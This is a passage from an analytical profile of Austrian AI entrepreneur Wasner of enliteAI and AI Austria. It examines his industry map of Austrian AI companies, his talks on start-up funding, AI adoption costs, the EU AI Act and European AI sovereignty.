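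A similar overlap existed at ADRA, where Wasner sat on the board as chief executive of enliteAI, not as chair of AI Austria, although the Dutch director represented a national AI coalition. ADRA reserves half of its seats for industry (Adra, 2025), so it accepts that companies on the board have an interest in research funding, and everyone on the board could see that he represented enliteAI. When he speaks for AI Austria, it is harder to see whose interests he represents. AI Austria does not appear to have faced public criticism over his two roles, or to have explained how it handles them.

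## Public commentary on AI, 2017 to 2026

The Austrian AI Landscape gave Wasner a subject to speak about in public well before enliteAI had its own products to sell. Venionaire Capital credits him with co-creating it in 2017, while his WeAreDevelopers biography calls him its publisher. Like the studies he had promoted at EFS, it was probably also publicity, in this case for a new consultancy, because companies want to be on a map of their national market and anyone who cites the figures is likely to name enliteAI.

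### What the Landscape counts

In April 2022 Wasner presented a new edition with more than 300 entries, 60 of them new, at an event on whether founders should choose Vienna or Tyrol. More than 150 entries were start-ups and "solution providers", presumably established firms that sell AI systems or services. The edition also added a cluster for early adopters.

enliteAI sorts the companies by what their AI is for. In 2022, 55% worked on applications for particular industries. Another 20% belonged to the "AI techstack", which probably means the tools and infrastructure that other developers build on. The remaining companies offered AI for business functions (17%) or "enterprise intelligence" (8%).

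A 2024 footnote in Wasner's slides excludes general IT service providers, even those with AI skills. The slides give no other rule for which companies count, and they do not explain how enliteAI finds companies or how much AI a company must use to qualify. This matters because after 2022 almost any software company could describe itself as an AI company.

Wasner (2024) gave newer figures for the Landscape in *Beyond the Hype*, a talk at the qualityaustria Forum on 12 March. The Landscape then included more than 300 companies and start-ups, over 50 universities and research institutions, 70 "ecosystem players" such as investors, and 50 international players.

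These totals are not a reliable measure of growth. In 2019 Junge Wirtschaft reported a count of more than 40 AI start-ups from enliteAI's map. In 2022 Wasner put average growth at 25% a year, and at that rate 40 start-ups would have become about 63 by 2021, not 150. In 2024 he gave a growth rate of 10%, which would have turned 150 into about 200, not 300. The company probably both found many start-ups it had previously missed and counted different things under similar names.

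The geographic figures are more reliable, since a change in categories is less likely to distort them. In both presentations, about 55% of the start-ups were in Vienna. In 2024, about another 30% were in Styria and Upper Austria, which Wasner had already described as strong local ecosystems supported by their universities.

### Conferences, interviews and a podcast

Early press coverage dealt more with Wasner's organisations than with his opinions. In 2019, brutkasten wrote about AI Austria's cooperation with Hochreiter and the universities. When AIN.UA quoted Wasner in December 2023, at the time of enliteAI's funding round, he was explaining the company's history.

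ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in March 2024 Wasner gave an introductory talk on AI at the qualityaustria Forum for non-specialists who wanted to know what generative AI meant for their companies. The talk's German subtitle translates as "why AI has come to stay and how we can benefit from it".

Wasner made public appearances more often in 2025 and 2026. On Venionaire Capital's podcast in 2025, he discussed changes in founding teams, the hardware modern AI needs, and value-based pricing, which means charging according to what a product is worth to the customer rather than what it costs to make. The episode notes link to Q.ANT, a company working on photonic computing, which uses light for calculations. In July 2025, he joined a panel on AI sovereignty at the WeAreDevelopers World Congress in Berlin. European Forum Alpbach listed him as a speaker in both 2025 and 2026.

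On 8 July 2026 he was on two more panels at the Berlin congress, according to WeAreDevelopers. One was about physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots, and the other was about getting AI from prototype to production. By then he was also hosting "AI Talk", a weekly podcast in which he commented on current AI news.

Wasner is therefore a regular conference speaker, and most of his engagements with known dates took place in the last two years. We cannot infer from this how often newspapers and broadcasters quote him. Venionaire, which hosted the 2025 interview, is an investment firm, not a news organisation.

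Organisers introduce Wasner in different ways. Venionaire Capital calls him "the AI expert in Austria", while Orgatec and Rise of AI present him as the head of a start-up and of an association. In 2025 European Forum Alpbach described him as an entrepreneur and think-tank founder who "champions AI" to make Austria and Europe more competitive. Its 2026 programme entry began with enliteAI and the sale of one of that company's businesses.

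All of them name enliteAI, but none explains how his connection to it bears on the subject, for instance that a speaker on AI adoption runs a company that has sold AI projects. Wasner was fairly open about this himself in March 2024. His last slide listed his posts at enliteAI, AI Austria and ADRA, and he labelled his remarks on the public sector as personal observations, some of them "from a startup perspective".

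### Austria's competitiveness

Wasner's most specific criticism of Austria is about funding for AI start-ups. In 2024 he compared Austrian AI start-ups with international ones at the seed stage (the first substantial round) and in the larger Series A and B rounds that normally follow.

| Stage | Average round, international | Average round, Austria | "Survival rate", international | "Survival rate", Austria |
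|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | €4–6 million | €0.5–2 million | 48% | under 30% |
| Series A | €14–18 million | €5–7 million | 30% | under 5% |
| Series B | €30–40 million | €20–25 million | 15% | under 3% |

The gap in round size is widest at the seed stage and narrows later, but by then few Austrian companies are left. Small first rounds may leave start-ups too little time to reach the results that Series A investors want to see.

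"Survival" is a misleading word here. The international figures come from a study of the venture capital funnel by the research firm CB Insights, which tracks how many start-ups go on to raise more money. A company that lives on its sales, or that someone buys early, can drop out of such a count without having failed. enliteAI, for example, raised a €2 million seed round, at the top of Wasner's Austrian range, and has no Series A on record, but it still sold Detekt. Wasner named sources only for the international columns, so the Austrian percentages presumably come from enliteAI's own data.

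He was sceptical about how start-ups announce their funding. In his example, a company boasts of a "huge investment" of €2 million, but investors have put in only €600,000, and government grants make up the other €1 to 1.4 million. He said valuations were often up to 60% lower than the publicity implied. His own company, enliteAI, had announced a round of exactly €2 million three months earlier. Nothing suggests that he was describing it, but his warning is a reason to ask how much of any such total comes from grants.

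By Wasner's count, 70% of Austria's AI start-ups had received public funding. He took the audience through the main grant programmes, including one offering up to €800,000 to seed-stage companies built on new research and another offering up to €150,000 for adopting AI. The latter could cover up to 80% of a €180,000 project. He knew the subject first-hand, as the company he headed was about to start a publicly funded project.

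His judgement of Austria was mixed. He concluded that it had the most top AI research institutions per head because it had three of the 39 ELLIS units. This counts only members of one network as top institutions, and in a country of nine million people a single unit changes the ratio considerably. But AI Austria had campaigned for an ELLIS site in 2019, so having three units by 2024 was real progress.

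He also showed a line attributed to Gustav Mahler, who supposedly planned to move to Austria when the world ended because everything happens there fifty years later. A government would find Wasner's joke much less comfortable than Millinger's 2018 description of Austria as a champion of applied AI.

Wasner's tone had been more optimistic in 2022, when he spoke of companies "born global, made in Austria" and of corporations setting up digital business units. Even then he was unimpressed by the government, and presented its AI strategy under the headings "How it started" and "How its going", a common joke format for plans that have disappointed. The change in tone may be partly due to the occasion, since an event about where to found a company calls for some encouragement.

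### How companies should use AI

In 2024, Wasner argued for adopting AI on the grounds that ordinary companies could now afford it. He divided its recent history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012, companies bought forecasting, image recognition and similar systems. Developing a model cost more than €100,000, not including integration into the business. Projects took six to 18 months and needed people with doctorates. In the second wave, which began with generative AI, ordinary developers could finish a project in weeks for far less than €100,000.

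Wasner's reason was that most companies no longer have to train a model from scratch. He put the cost of training Google's PaLM, a large general model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), at €7 to 15 million. By his figures, a specialised model with one or two billion parameters cost €1 to 2 million, and fine-tuning, which means training an existing open model further on a company's own examples, cost €100 to €1,000. He marked the cheaper options as relevant for small and medium-sized firms.

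That last figure can only be the price of the computation. Someone still has to collect the examples, check the results and connect the model to the company's other software, which can easily cost a hundred times as much. But the broader point holds up well, and prices have kept falling since.

He suggested starting with routine work such as writing code, drafting manuals and grant proposals, searching patents, or processing invoices and service tickets. To show how fast the second wave was spreading, he noted that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while first-wave products had needed 1,500 to 2,000 days. The comparison is less striking than it looks because, by his own account, first-wave products were sold mainly to businesses and second-wave products to consumers.

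Wasner named four technologies of the second wave: large language models, diffusion models (which generate images), AI chips and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, enliteAI's speciality, is an odd one to call new, since the AlphaZero program that enliteAI adapted for power grids dates from 2017. A reasonable case for including it is that developers also use it to train chatbots, but its inclusion also placed Wasner's own company in the newer wave.

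He was more critical of public bodies. He said procurement took very long for projects above €50,000, and start-ups often could not tell who was responsible for the problem or where the money would come from. Connecting a product to the customer's existing systems used up much of the budget. He also described an "anti-network effect", in which an internal project slows down as more colleagues learn about it, presumably because each new department raises its own objections. These complaints probably draw on experience, since Detekt's main reference customer was the City of Vienna, though he did not name any authority.

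The same list included the difficulty of getting from a trial to regular use, which is his most consistent theme as a speaker. One of his Berlin panels covered it two years later.

### The AI Act and European independence

In 2024, Wasner discussed several "(mis)conceptions", the first of which was "Regulation will kill our business". He answered it with a slide on the EU's AI Act and the figure "70–80% of applications". This was most likely the share he expected to face few or no obligations, because the law puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. If so, he was telling companies that most of them had little to fear from the law.

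AI Austria had taken a similar position in its response to the European Commission's 2021 proposal. It praised the consultation and supported the aim of "an ecosystem of trust and excellence". Its first objection was that the draft defined AI by technology. Under the heading "same effect same regulation", it warned that a company could avoid the rules by getting the same result with a technique outside the definition. The argument is sound, and it also suits AI companies, which would otherwise have duties that competitors using conventional software avoid. The final law dropped the draft's list of techniques. The response gave the association's position, and Wasner may or may not have written any of it.

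Wasner's WeAreDevelopers profile describes him as an "advocate for European AI sovereignty", the idea that Europe should not depend on foreign companies for essential AI. He discussed what this would take with Hecker and other panellists in *AI Sovereignty*, a half-hour panel in July 2025. The organiser's summaries do not attribute points to individual speakers, so they show the direction of the debate but not Wasner's own answers.

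The panel saw the United States ahead in large language models and Europe strong in industrial data and applications. It saw energy as China's long-term advantage because of the country's heavy investment in solar power and its grid. The EU's planned "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, would not be enough, since Europe would also need hardware makers, software suppliers and customers with real problems to solve. The German armed forces' use of Google Cloud showed how hard the choice can be, because it gives them leading technology but makes them dependent on a foreign supplier. WeAreDevelopers' *AI sovereignty* mentions using two cloud vendors, together with local partners, to limit that dependence.

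The panel blamed a fragmented market and a shortage of capital more than the AI Act for start-ups leaving Europe. As remedies, it discussed a common legal form for companies and the use of public pension funds for venture capital. It also heard that the technology sector should learn from older industries how to influence regulation instead of treating it as an obstacle. Wasner probably agreed with much of this, since it all fits what his slides from the year before said about the funding gap and regulation.

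### Jobs, bias and the limits of AI

Wasner also listed "AI will put us out of job" among the misconceptions. He showed two prominent studies with opposite conclusions, and then the history of earlier technologies. He said that AI makes employees more productive and happier. As evidence, he cited an MIT study in which, by his summary, ChatGPT improved the quality of work by 10% and reduced inequality between more and less skilled workers by 20%.

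This evidence does not answer the question. An experiment can show that people do a task better with ChatGPT, but not how many of them their employer will still need. If each person gets more done, a company can produce more or employ fewer people, depending on demand for what it makes. The conflicting studies he had just shown better reflected the uncertainty.

The list also included "AI has bias", with examples from facial recognition and from research in Australia and Sweden on discrimination against women. Wasner put the "mis" of "misconceptions" in brackets, so he may have regarded some of these statements as partly true.

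Wasner replied "It depends" to the claim that AI is smarter than humans. He said AI had overtaken people in a variety of tasks, but "mostly perception tasks", such as recognising images. He also repeated a comparison credited to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that today's AI is like having 10,000 interns. The remark about perception was already too narrow in March 2024, when his own list of uses included writing code and text, and it is badly out of date now.

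Wasner's slides do not cover catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of very capable AI systems or using them to cause mass harm. The talk was about efficiency, for business people, and would not be expected to cover such risks, so their absence does not show what he thinks about them.
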